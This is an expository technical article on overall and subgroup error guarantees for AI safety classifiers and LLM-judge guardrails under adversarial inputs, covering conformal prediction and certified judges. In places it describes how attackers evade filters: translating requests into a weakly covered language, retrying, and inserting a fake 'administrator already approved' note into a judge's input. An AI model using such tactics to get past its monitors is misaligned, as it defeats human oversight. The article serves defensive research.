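# Overall and subgroup error guarantees for classifiers when an adversary chooses the inputs

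## What an overall error rate promises

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and ordinary mail. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, sorts requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, into harmful and harmless. Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first computes a score s(x) for the input x, which should be higher the more likely the input is to be harmful. The system then flags the input if s(x) is at least a fixed threshold t. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones. The model doesn't determine the threshold, so someone has to choose it.

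One way to choose a filter's threshold is to measure how often it refuses ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team set thresholds at the point where a filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with a chatbot, and their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. Both figures are averages over whatever people happen to send, and they measure how often the filter interferes with ordinary use. They don't measure how often it lets a weapons request through, which the team studied separately by paying people to attack the system.

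An overall error rate can be correct and still be a poor guide to how a filter performs when someone is trying to get past it. A few definitions and some arithmetic show why.

### The rates

The label Y is 1 if an input is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The variable F is 1 if the classifier flags the input and 0 if it does not. P(F = 0 | Y = 1) is the probability that the classifier does not flag an input, given that it is harmful.

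- The miss rate is P(F = 0 | Y = 1), the share of harmful inputs that get through.
- The false alarm rate is P(F = 1 | Y = 0), the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags.
- The overall error rate, which statisticians also call marginal, is P(F ≠ Y), the share of errors among random draws from a stated population.
- A conditional error rate is P(F ≠ Y | X in A), the share of errors among inputs with a stated property A, such as a language, a topic or a true label.

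The miss rate and the false alarm rate are thus conditional error rates themselves, with the true label as the property. Many sources use other names for them: *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, has "false negative rate" for the miss rate and "false positive rate" for the false alarm rate. If π = P(Y = 1) is the base rate, meaning the share of inputs that are harmful, the pieces fit together like this:

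overall error rate = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate

An overall error rate is always measured over some population. It combines misses and false alarms if the population is all traffic, but it is just the miss rate if the population is all harmful requests, in every language and on every topic.

### The adversary's first choice is the true label

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A filter that never flags anything misses every harmful request, yet its overall error rate is only 0.1%, because the formula gives the miss rate a weight of 0.001. An attacker, however, sends only harmful requests, so for this sender π is 1 and only the miss rate counts. Sending only harmful requests takes no skill or knowledge of the classifier.

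The figure of one in 1,000 is realistic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for some kinds of harmful request in WildChat: about 0.5 per 1,000 for self-harm, 1.4 for hate and toxicity, 7.9 for violence and extremism, and 59 for sexual content. Requests for help with a nerve agent are presumably rarer than any of these.

The rarity of attacks also pushes thresholds towards leniency. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical 100,000 interactions, of which 100 are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of benign interactions alone will stop 90 attacks and disturb 999 benign interactions, so only 8.3% of its interventions hit an attack. With a tenth as many false alarms, the share rises to 47.4%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent re-arrest,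 gives the general requirement. At a base rate of 1%, a tool must flag true cases at 99 times the rate of false ones before half of its flags are right. At a base rate of 0.1%, it must flag them at 999 times the rate. A developer who wants flags to be informative will therefore keep the false alarm rate very low, which raises the miss rate for any given model.

The obvious remedy is to measure or guarantee the miss rate itself. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a filter that follows a conversation turn by turn and ends it when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold is set with ideas from conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's scores into sets of possible labels that contain the true one at a chosen overall rate. The probability that the set contains the true label is its coverage, and one minus coverage is the error rate.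 The method needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that played no part in training. *Conf-Guard* uses only malicious conversations for calibration, so its guarantee limits the share of attacks that succeed. It calls this "much stronger" than a guarantee about a random conversation, which may well be benign. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the filter that never fires meets any guarantee about random conversations up to 99.9%, even though it misses every attack.

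The guarantee still assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration conversations and the new one together would not change their joint distribution. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who picks attackers at random from a finite pool and lets each one attack as hard as they can. Attackers can adapt freely within a conversation, but chance still determines which attacker appears, and the guarantee is an average over the pool.

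### How bad one stratum can be

An attacker who is bound to send harmful requests can still choose which ones. Call a part of the population a stratum if something other than the classifier's mistakes defines it; a language will do. Let e be the overall error rate, d the stratum's share of the population, and r the error rate inside the stratum. The errors inside the stratum are some of the errors in the whole population, so

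d × r ≤ e, and therefore r ≤ e/d,

with a cap at 1, since no rate can exceed 100%. The stratum reaches the bound when every error in the population falls inside it. At an overall rate of 1%, a stratum with half the population can have an error rate of 2%, one with a tenth of it 10%, and one with a hundredth or less can fail every time. Someone who knows only e and d cannot improve on this.

Statisticians have long known about this problem, mostly from settings without an adversary. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that neither group need be happy with 5% as the probability of error. If half the population are men, 10% is the most the bound allows for them, since it is 5% divided by one half. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free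 conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose statements hold for 95% of patients but for none under 25. The bound allows this as long as the under-25s make up no more than 5% of the patients.

Barber and colleagues also use the inequality to work out how low the overall error rate must be to protect each group. Keeping the overall rate under 0.5% keeps the rate under 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They find this solution unsatisfactory because a predictor that is wrong only once in 200 cases will usually have to give very vague predictions. For a filter, the equivalent is flagging a great deal of harmless traffic.

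Error rates in actual strata can be far below the bound. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, tested a system that silences false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, under a limit of 5% on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. Recordings without a usable pulse signal made up 6% of their evaluations. Over repeated runs on the same data, 16 of the 213 alarms that the system silenced in that stratum were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The limit held overall and failed in the stratum in two runs out of three. They correctly describe this as "the guarantee working as specified". If all 196 mistakes had fallen on the recordings without a pulse signal, the rate there would have been 92% and the overall rate would have been the same.

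### A worked example

A hypothetical filter misses 1% of harmful requests, or 1,000 out of 100,000. One language accounts for 2,000 of those requests (2%), and the filter misses 800 of them (40%). It misses the other 200 among the remaining 98,000 requests, a rate of about 0.2%. The error rates of real safety classifiers also differ between languages.

Now suppose all the attackers switch to that language, which they can do with a translation program. The miss rate rises to 40%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The published 1% is still true of the population it described, in which 2% of harmful requests came in that language, but now all of them do.

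The overall miss rate rises even if only some attackers switch to the weak language. If that language's share of harmful requests grows from 2% to 10%, the miss rate goes to about 4.2%, and at one half it is about 20%. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the published figure implies that an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to succeed, but in the weak language the average is only 2.5.

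The bound would have allowed 50% in a stratum of this size, so 40% is fairly close to the worst that a 1% average can conceal. Someone who knows the miss rate in each language can compute a tighter bound than e/d for groups defined by language. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines the worst-case error as the highest average error over all subpopulations that make up at least a given share of the whole, where the analyst decides which attributes may define a subpopulation. It shows that this equals the average error over the worst part of the required size when the population is ranked by error rate given those attributes. In the example, with language as the only attribute, the worst tenth of the population consists of the whole weak language plus some of the rest, and its miss rate is about 8.2%. The worst fiftieth is the weak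 language alone, at 40%.

Going below a fiftieth changes nothing if language is the only attribute. With finer attributes it might, since every request on some topic within the weak language could get through. At the extreme, the attributes include the whole input and its label, which Li and colleagues call the most conservative choice. The worst part of the population then consists of the mistakes, plus correctly classified inputs if there are too few mistakes to fill it, and the tail average is again e/d. So the bound describes an adversary who can pick out individual errors. Most adversaries know less, and how far they fall short of the bound depends on the attributes they can see and act on.

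### Choosing, altering and changing the context

An adversary can do more than switch languages. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that research on them had mostly studied an odd opponent, who receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. They asked where the starting point comes from and whether the attacker gets to choose it. A spammer, for instance, writes the whole message from scratch and cares only that it delivers the advertisement.

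Choosing which inputs to send is a different power from altering them. In the simplest form of choosing, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker sends unaltered inputs and hopes that the classifier will get an ordinary example wrong. Any classifier with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable to this attack. The e/d bound applies in full when the adversary only chooses inputs, because every input comes from the population that the developer measured.

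An adversary with the power of altering starts from a particular input and modifies it. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a system that looks for copyrighted video. The match has to stay watchable, but viewers will not mind if the pirate crops the picture, puts a large border around it or films it off a television screen. Such inputs may have made up practically none of the population behind the published error rate. If so, e/d is larger than 1 and the published rate sets no limit on the error rate for these inputs.

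A third power is to change the context in which the classifier scores an input, without changing the input itself. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, study language models that answer multiple-choice questions after reading other AI agents' answers. In an example with made-up numbers, calibration has fixed the rule "keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.42". On its own, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so that answer stays in the set. After the model reads several messages that all assert the same wrong answer, the probability falls to 0.25 and the correct answer drops out, although the wording of the question has not changed. They call this a score-mechanism shift, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but the distribution of the score for a given input changes. Their attacker can also choose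 which questions to attack, so an adversary can combine these powers.

Whether changing the context is a separate power depends partly on how one defines the input. If the input includes the other agents' messages, changing the context is a way of altering the input. Hu and Su consider this definition and reply that it would not restore the guarantee, because the defender would need to know how often each context occurs, and the attacker can change the contexts after seeing the defender's estimate. Their narrower definition seems natural for a certificate about questions, but the wider one seems more natural for a safety classifier that reads the whole conversation.

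### Three answers

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a developer should certify. Some would certify the average error rate over a carefully chosen population, as Zhang and colleagues do when they calibrate on attacks alone. This guarantee needs few assumptions and covers future attackers to the extent that they resemble those in the calibration set.

Others propose certifying named groups separately. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied models that may decline to answer. With a single overall limit, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials once the mix of groups shifted, even without an attacker. They therefore set a separate threshold for each group in a hierarchy of subjects and difficulty levels, which reduced the share of questions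 answered by 22 to 37 percentage points in their main experiments. This keeps the error rate under the limit when an attacker moves between certified groups, but not when the attacker finds a weak group that nobody named. Researchers have proved that no useful method can cover every possible subgroup.

The remaining answer is not to rely on an average error rate where an adversary picks the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of statistical malware detectors, which people often deploy on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. These detectors are used where attackers have little to gain from evading them, or to route malicious files that have already done damage to the right human experts. The argument that the system is secure then does not depend on the detector's error rate. Gilmer and colleagues would still presume that a defence has made the system less secure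 if it raises the error rate on ordinary test data.

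## The case for guaranteeing the overall rate

A filter's expected number of mistakes is the number of inputs it screens times its overall error rate, whichever strata the mistakes fall in. A filter that screens a million harmless requests a day with a 0.1% false alarm rate will block about 1,000 of them, and the total nuisance is the same whether those requests come in one language or in fifty. The same goes for misses, as long as one miss does about as much damage as another. So if future inputs resemble past ones, a developer who wants to minimize total harm and nuisance should care about the overall error rate.

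Average guarantees also need few labelled examples, and they don't require a good model or knowledge of the input distribution. For a 5% limit, 19 labelled examples can be enough, whereas a separate 5% limit for every combination of 50 languages and 20 topics would take at least 19 examples for each of the 1,000 combinations. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) make a similar argument about computation in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* Proving that no small alteration of an input would change a classifier's answer may take thousands of runs of the model on that input, which they consider wasteful because most of the inputs a system receives are not adversarial.

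### How split conformal prediction works

The standard tool for such guarantees is split conformal prediction, which Vovk calls inductive conformal prediction. It has four steps.

1. Train a model on part of the data, and set aside n other labelled examples as the calibration set.
2. Choose a score m(x, y) that is small when the label y seems to fit the input x. The usual choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
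3. Compute this score for every calibration example, using its true label, and sort the n results. Let α be the acceptable error rate, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, or infinity if k is larger than n.
4. For a new input x, output the set of all labels y with m(x, y) ≤ q.

If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the probability that the set leaves out the true label is at most α. Vovk calls this "almost obvious". The proof puts the n calibration scores in a list with the score of the new example under its true label, which is still unknown. The set leaves out the true label exactly when at least k calibration scores are strictly smaller than the new score. In any list of n + 1 numbers, at most n + 1 − k can have k or more strictly smaller numbers in the list. Exchangeability makes the new example equally likely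 to be any of the n + 1 entries, so the probability of an error is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). This is no more than α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

The proof holds regardless of the model's quality or the distribution's shape, but it requires the score function to be independent of the calibration examples, so the model has to be trained on other data.

Suppose a developer has nine calibration examples and accepts an error rate of 20%. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.13, 0.20, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.88. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.62, and the set includes every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.38. If the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.97 for a request, the set contains only that label. If the probability is 0.55, the set contains both labels, since 0.55 and 0.45 are both above 0.38, and the developer might send the request to a human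 reviewer. Only two of the new score's ten possible ranks lead to an error, which gives the 20% error rate.

With the same nine examples and a limit of 5%, k would be 10, which is more than the number of examples, so q would be infinite and every set would contain both labels. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless. q is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 examples for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Even with enough examples, a poor model will usually produce sets that contain most of the labels.

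### The calibration set one actually has

The probability in this proof is over the draws of both the calibration set and the new input. But a developer calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on millions of inputs. If the calibration set is unrepresentative, the error rate could stay at 8% even though the target was 5%.

Vovk shows that a large excess is unlikely. He assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which is somewhat stronger than exchangeability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate of the resulting predictor is at most

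E = α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

To see why, consider the fraction E of the population whose true labels get the worst scores. The error rate can exceed E only if at most αn of the n calibration examples come from this part of the population, although the expected number is nE. This number follows a binomial distribution, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of such a shortfall is at most exp(−2n(E − α)²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for E gives the formula.

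With 999 calibration examples and both α and δ at 5%, the formula gives a limit of 8.9%. Vovk's sharper version, which uses the binomial distribution directly, gives about 6.2%. Calibrating at a smaller α can bring the limit down to 5%, but it takes more data. Under the sharper version, the minimum number of examples rises from 19 to 59 for a 5% limit, and from 99 to 299 for a 1% limit.

Vovk tried the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam, with 999 for calibration, 1,000 for testing and α at 5%. Over eight random runs, the measured error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%. Some of this variation comes from the test emails rather than the calibration set, and Vovk says other random seeds usually gave fewer errors. Few of the sets were uninformative, with 0.4% containing both labels and about 1% containing neither.

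### From prediction sets to miss rates

The same argument can limit a filter's miss rate if it is applied only to harmful examples. Vovk describes the reverse case for spam filters, where the worse mistake is to throw away a genuine email. For a safety classifier, one sorts the harmfulness scores of n harmful calibration examples from lowest to highest and sets the threshold t at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 harmful examples and α at 5%, this is the fifth lowest. A new harmful request then gets through only if its score is among the five lowest of the 100 scores, counting its own, which has a probability of at most 5%.

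Zhang and colleagues extended this to whole conversations, and their experiments suggest how many calibration attacks are needed. They used an automated attacker with 13 strategies and human-written attacks, and found no violation of the guarantee across 78 combinations of data set, setting and underlying classifier. The guarantee held with only 15 calibration attacks, although with so few, no useful threshold can guarantee a miss rate below 1/16. Results with 60 attacks were nearly the same as with 416.

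The guarantee does not limit how many harmless conversations the filter will stop. Zhang and colleagues also set thresholds so that the filter stopped 5% of harmless conversations. In the version that reads the model's responses, their best filters missed between 3% and 13% of the automated attacks. They missed 20% of the attacks written by people against a model with its normal safety training, and 47% against a model that the researchers had instructed to comply. A developer who wanted to miss only 5% of human-written attacks would have to stop many more harmless conversations.

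### Certified judges

Many filters don't output a score. A common design, the language-model judge, is a general-purpose model with a system prompt that tells it to answer "block" or "allow". The companies that host such models often don't reveal the underlying probabilities, and when they don't, there is no threshold to calibrate. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) instead search among system prompts for the one that lets the most benign inputs pass while its miss rate is certifiably below a target α.

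Their simpler procedure generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests each one on m malicious examples that the generator never saw. If a prompt misses j of them, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest miss rate at which j or fewer misses would still have a probability of β. Vovk points out that his binomial formula is nearly the same as this usual bound for errors on held-out data, except that it contains the planned number of errors instead of the observed one. Because any of the 20 prompts could look good by luck, Jawad and colleagues divide their failure probability of 10% by 20 and use β = 0.5% for each. They keep the prompts whose bound is below α and pick the one that passes the most benign examples.

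The bound is demanding when data are scarce. One of their data sets had 149 malicious examples for certification. To certify a 10% miss rate there, a prompt may miss at most 5 of them, or 3.4%. With the 903 examples in their largest set it may miss about 7%. In four of twelve prompt-injection settings none of the 20 prompts qualified. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions to an AI system in the text it reads.)

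A second procedure therefore rewrites prompts in response to the certification results. Each new prompt then depends on the certification data, which would normally invalidate the bound. The procedure keeps the bound valid by giving the search only coarse information about those data and counting each query against the 10%. It certified a prompt in all twelve settings.

Every certified prompt kept its miss rate within the target on fresh test data. Jawad and colleagues also redrew the splits of one data set 50 times. At a 20% target, the rewriting procedure certified a prompt in 49 cases, and the test miss rate was below 20% in all of them, averaging 9%. The certificates were therefore conservative, and strict targets led to many benign inputs being blocked. With one of the two judge models, the prompt certified at 10% on that data set missed 2% of attacks but let only 58% of benign inputs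 pass. The prompt certified at 30% missed 20% of attacks and let 86% of benign inputs pass.

If a procedure can refuse to certify, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can exceed δ. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which is about predicting whether a language model's reasoning is correct, shows that this chance can be as high as δ divided by the probability of issuing a certificate. If δ is 10% and the procedure issues a certificate half the time, an issued certificate can have up to a 20% chance of being wrong. If it issues one only a tenth of the time, the bound is 100%. The correction is negligible for the 50 redrawn splits because the procedure almost always found a prompt.

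These certificates all use up labelled examples that could have gone into training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) avoids this by certifying a fine-tuned judge on its own training data. The bound is the training error plus a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the fine-tuning changed, divided by the number of examples. There are few short descriptions, so none is likely to fit the data well by luck. In the paper's smallest case, the change takes 80 bits to describe.

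They obtained informative bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence, using data sets of between 792 and about 300,000 examples. On the largest data set, the upper bounds for their most compact method ranged from 17% to 23% across five judges. The bound for standard fine-tuning, whose changes took at least 800,000 bits to describe, was no better than 100%. A bound of 17% is loose for a safety filter. Because it covers misses and false alarms together, it barely constrains the miss rate if harmful examples are a small part of the sample.

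### Certificates that allow for altered inputs

The proof above requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, and an input that an attacker has altered is not. Two recent certificates require only that the original input be exchangeable with those examples, and they assume a limit on how the attacker can alter it.

Zargarbashi and colleagues start from randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input, about 2,000 for an image, and can prove that no alteration below a certain size changes the answer. They replace the proof with a faster proxy that adds noise to the input once and approves the answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold. The slower method runs only on a calibration set of 200 to 500 inputs, which need no labels, to find those whose answers it cannot prove stable. They set the threshold high enough that the proxy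 rarely approves such inputs. This limits the false-approval rate, the share of future inputs where the proxy approves the answer although an alteration has changed it. An approved answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only stability.

With false approvals limited to 5% and a small permitted alteration, the proxy approved 56% of test images, compared with 70% for the full method, and its measured false-approval rate was 2.3%. It needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those determined the label. As the permitted alteration grows, the proxy falls further behind the full method in relative terms. On a news classification task, it approved 71% of texts against one inserted token (a word or piece of a word), where the full method certified 89%. Against five inserted tokens, it approved 4.5%, compared with 14.6%. In one experiment the measured false-approval rate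 was 5.8%, slightly above the limit. This can happen because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the rate for a single set can exceed the limit. Vovk's formula closes this gap for ordinary conformal prediction.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers AI agents that send emails, move money or edit files. A judge scores each action the agent proposes, and a gate blocks the action if the score is too high. Suppose an episode has at most H steps and the developer wants the probability that the gate lets through any unsafe action during the episode to be at most α. If the unsafe actions in the calibration set are exchangeable with those in deployment, it is enough to calibrate the miss rate per step to α/H, because the probabilities of a miss at each step then add up to at most α.

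Now an attacker inserts up to a fixed number of tokens into the text that the judge reads, while the action itself stays the same. Let η be the most that such an insertion can raise the miss rate at any threshold. The limit for the whole episode then becomes α + Hη. To get back to α, the developer calibrates each step to the tighter target

α/H − η,

which works only if someone has verified that η is smaller than α/H. With ten steps and an overall limit of 5%, the target per step is 0.5%. If η is 0.2%, the developer must calibrate to 0.3% instead, which takes at least 333 examples of forbidden actions. If η is 1%, no target will do.

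Ray's own measurements suggest that η is often much too large. A 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. He measured this at one fixed threshold, and the effect could differ at a calibrated one. Ray also had only 35 examples of violations and used half of them at a time for calibration. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, a 5% target always leads to the rule "block everything", so all 23 judges he tested ended up with it. At a 10% target, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless items.

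Under both certificates, the adversary may alter an input but may not choose which inputs to start from. Zargarbashi and colleagues say explicitly that the adversary must not control the data distribution, and they describe such control as a subpopulation shift.

### Where the assumptions hold

Jawad and colleagues write that a change in the mix of attacks, the user population or the judge model can invalidate their certificate. Lamb and colleagues write that changing the system prompt of the supervised model is enough to invalidate theirs. It can cover adversarial prompts, but only in the proportions found in the sample. Zhang and colleagues expect new jailbreak techniques to appear all the time. When they calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, their guarantee held in most cases but not all.

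The certificates cover adaptive adversaries only within narrow limits, if at all. Ray and Zargarbashi and colleagues consider attackers who may know the model and tailor their alterations to it, but only up to a permitted size. Jawad and colleagues exclude adaptive adversaries from their guarantee. As a separate diagnostic, they tested a persistent attacker, who sends up to 100 variants of the same attack and succeeds if any passes. Their prompt with the 10% target let through at most 7% of 30 such attacks, while prompts from two ordinary optimisers let through 80%. That 10%-target prompt also seems to be the one that blocked 42% of benign inputs, so some of its resistance may simply come from blocking many inputs.

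None of the certificates gives a guarantee for a particular subpopulation. The guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues is "not conditional on any particular input, class, or subpopulation", and Jawad and colleagues note that their benign pass rate may hide unequal error rates across user groups. Averages can also hide failures within a single action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that an average over all the arguments of an agent's tool call can stay within its limit while a rare but dangerous field, such as the payment recipient, exceeds its own limit.

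The assumptions are still realistic in some deployments, most clearly for a fixed archive. Suppose a company wants to find harmful material in ten million stored documents. It can draw a random sample, have people label it, calibrate the filter on the harmful examples and run it on the remaining documents. Random sampling makes the examples exchangeable. It doesn't matter if adversaries wrote some of the documents, as long as they can't add or change any after the company has drawn its sample. Zargarbashi and colleagues include dataset auditing among their suggested uses.

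An overall guarantee also suits false alarms on ordinary traffic, because people with harmless requests do not search for the wording most likely to get them blocked. Last month's harmless requests are therefore a reasonable guide to this month's, and a developer can recalibrate on recent samples as traffic drifts. For misses, the average rate is informative when the harm is accidental, such as when an agent emails personal data to the wrong person without anyone tricking it.

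With agents, though, the gate can change its own inputs. In a paired test on 389 tasks, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the gate and 5 that succeeded only with it. Those 5 succeeded because the agent did something else after the gate blocked an action. Calibration examples from runs without the gate may therefore not match the inputs the gate receives in use, even if the attacker does nothing new.

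Finally, a bounded rate of mistakes may be tolerable where a fast filter only decides which inputs get a slower check. Zargarbashi and colleagues mention this use and tested a version that applies the full method whenever the proxy rejects an input. It needed 829 runs per image instead of 2,000. Inputs that the proxy wrongly approves never reach the full method, so this arrangement suits tasks where an occasional miss does little damage.

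## The case for guarantees by group

In Vovk's example of a predictor that errs only for men, the advertised 5% error rate is wrong for both men and women. Advocates of guarantees by group conclude that the limit should hold separately in every group that matters, such as requests in one language or requests that are in fact harmful.

There is a further reason when a filter is under attack. Suppose its miss rate r is at most α in each of k groups, and attackers send a share w of their harmful requests from each group. Their overall miss rate is the weighted average

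w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ ≤ α,

because the shares add up to 1 and none of the rates exceeds α. This holds for any shares, including 100% in the weakest group. If the filter in the earlier worked example had kept to its 1% miss rate in every language, attackers would have gained nothing by translating their requests.

### Calibration within categories

Split conformal prediction needs only a small change to give such guarantees. Vovk assigns every example to a category, which may depend on the input, the label or both. To decide whether a label y belongs in the prediction set for a new input x, the method compares the score of (x, y) only with the scores of calibration examples in the same category. If the categories are languages, each language gets its own threshold. The proof is the same as before, except that the new example is equally likely to have any rank among the examples of its own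 category. The error probability is therefore at most α in each category. Vovk also allows a different limit for each category, since some mistakes do more harm than others.

The guarantees by category still hold if the mix of categories changes between calibration and use, because the proof involves no comparisons between examples from different categories. A developer can therefore collect calibration examples separately for each language, in whatever proportions are convenient.

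The category can also be the true label. This gives separate limits on the error rates for harmful and harmless inputs, which correspond to the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Because the true label of a new input is unknown, the method tests each label in turn, comparing the input with the harmful calibration examples to test "harmful" and with the harmless ones to test "harmless".

Vovk tried this on his spam data with a 5% error limit. With a single threshold, the error rate averaged 3.64% for genuine emails and 9.06% for spam over eight runs. Calibration by true label brought these averages to 5.10% and 5.15%. The drawback was small, as the share of sets that contained both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.15%. The error rate on spam still varied between 2.9% and 7.9% in single runs.

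Error rates can still differ between groups that are not calibrated separately. With the single threshold, Vovk found an error rate of 6.70% among messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% among those with many. He had expected the opposite, since messages with few dollar signs look more like ordinary email. To equalize these rates, he would have had to make the number of dollar signs a category too.

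### What each group costs

Each category now needs its own minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which is 99 for a 1% limit. A filter with fewer harmful examples than that in some language would have to block everything in that language. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. Even 99 is uncomfortably few for a 1% limit, because the threshold is then the lowest score among the 99 harmful examples, so one odd example can determine it.

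Rare groups are expensive to sample at random. If a language accounts for 2% of harmful requests, a developer needs a random sample of about 4,950 harmful requests to get 99 in that language. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding that many means labelling about five million requests. Paying people to write harmful requests in the language is much cheaper, but the guarantee then covers attackers only to the extent that their requests resemble the commissioned ones.

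Guarantees by group can also hurt people with harmless requests. A filter that misses 40% of harmful requests in some language probably has a model that separates harmful from harmless badly there. If the developer lowers the threshold enough to get the miss rate down to 1%, the filter will also flag many harmless requests. Speakers of that language will then have their ordinary requests blocked more often than other people do. Salem and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering, where fewer questions were answered with separate thresholds. A developer could limit both kinds of error in each language, but many prediction sets would then contain both labels, and somebody would have to review those requests by hand.

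### Groups that overlap

Vovk's categories can't overlap, but the groups people care about usually do. For example, a request can be a poem in Swahili about chemistry. Treating every combination of attributes as its own category avoids the overlap, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, which together need at least 101,376 calibration examples for a 1% limit. Barber and colleagues instead compute a threshold for every group and give each input the most cautious one among its groups. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) object in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that this method can be infeasible to compute and can lead to coverage far above the target.

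Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with overlapping groups by repeated correction. It works on probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, among the requests to which it gives a 30% probability of being harmful, about 30% are harmful, and likewise for every other probability. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each group on a given list. The algorithm is a loop:

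1. Look for a group and a probability level where the predictions are off. That is, among the group's members with predictions near that level, the share of harmful requests differs from the average prediction by some Δ larger than a tolerance.
2. Add Δ to the predictions for those requests.
3. Repeat until no group and level fail the check.

The loop ends even though correcting one group can create or widen a gap in another group that overlaps it. Each correction lowers the average squared error of the predictions by pΔ², where p is the share of the population it affects and Δ is the gap it corrects, and the squared error can't fall below zero. Suppose the squared error starts at 0.05 and the algorithm only corrects gaps of at least 5 percentage points in sets that make up at least 1% of the population. Each correction then removes at least 0.000025, so the algorithm makes at most 2,000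 corrections.

A classifier with a multicalibrated score can still have a very high miss rate. Suppose a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in some language, and one request in 1,000 there is harmful. If it gives every request in that language a probability of 0.1%, it is perfectly calibrated for that group, but any threshold above 0.1% will let every harmful request through. Limiting errors requires applying the idea behind multicalibration to prediction sets instead of probabilities. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) does this and measures coverage for each combination of group and threshold.

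### Guarantees over a class of reweightings

Gibbs and colleagues take a more general route. Let C be 1 if the prediction set contains the true label and 0 if it does not. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for every single input if and only if

E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

The equation is the overall guarantee when f is 1 everywhere, and the guarantee for a particular group when f is 1 inside that group and 0 outside. No useful method can satisfy the equation for all functions, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a class of functions that the developer chooses.

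A non-negative f also describes an adversary who selects inputs from the original population, sending each input x with probability proportional to f(x) times its original probability. If attackers raise the share of a language from 2% to 50%, for example, f is 25 for that language and about 0.51 for all the others. The true label of each input stays the same. Gibbs and colleagues allow this kind of change and prove that the error rate after reweighting is at most α for every non-negative f in the class.

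Attackers also select on the true label, since they send only harmful requests. A developer can handle this by treating harmful requests as the whole population and letting f describe which of them attackers prefer. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead lets the weights depend on both the input and the true label. Its guarantee for a group is approximate, and the permitted deviation is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population.

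Reweighting the original population covers only attacks that select requests from it. If an attacker alters a request into one that had zero probability in that population, reweighting can't represent the attack, because the altered request's probability stays zero under any weight.

#### How the method works

The threshold for an input is the sum of one amount for each group the input belongs to. The method finds these amounts by quantile regression, which minimizes the pinball loss. This loss is 1 − α for each unit that an example's score lies above its threshold, and α for each unit below. With α at 5%, the penalty per unit is 19 times as large above the threshold as below it.

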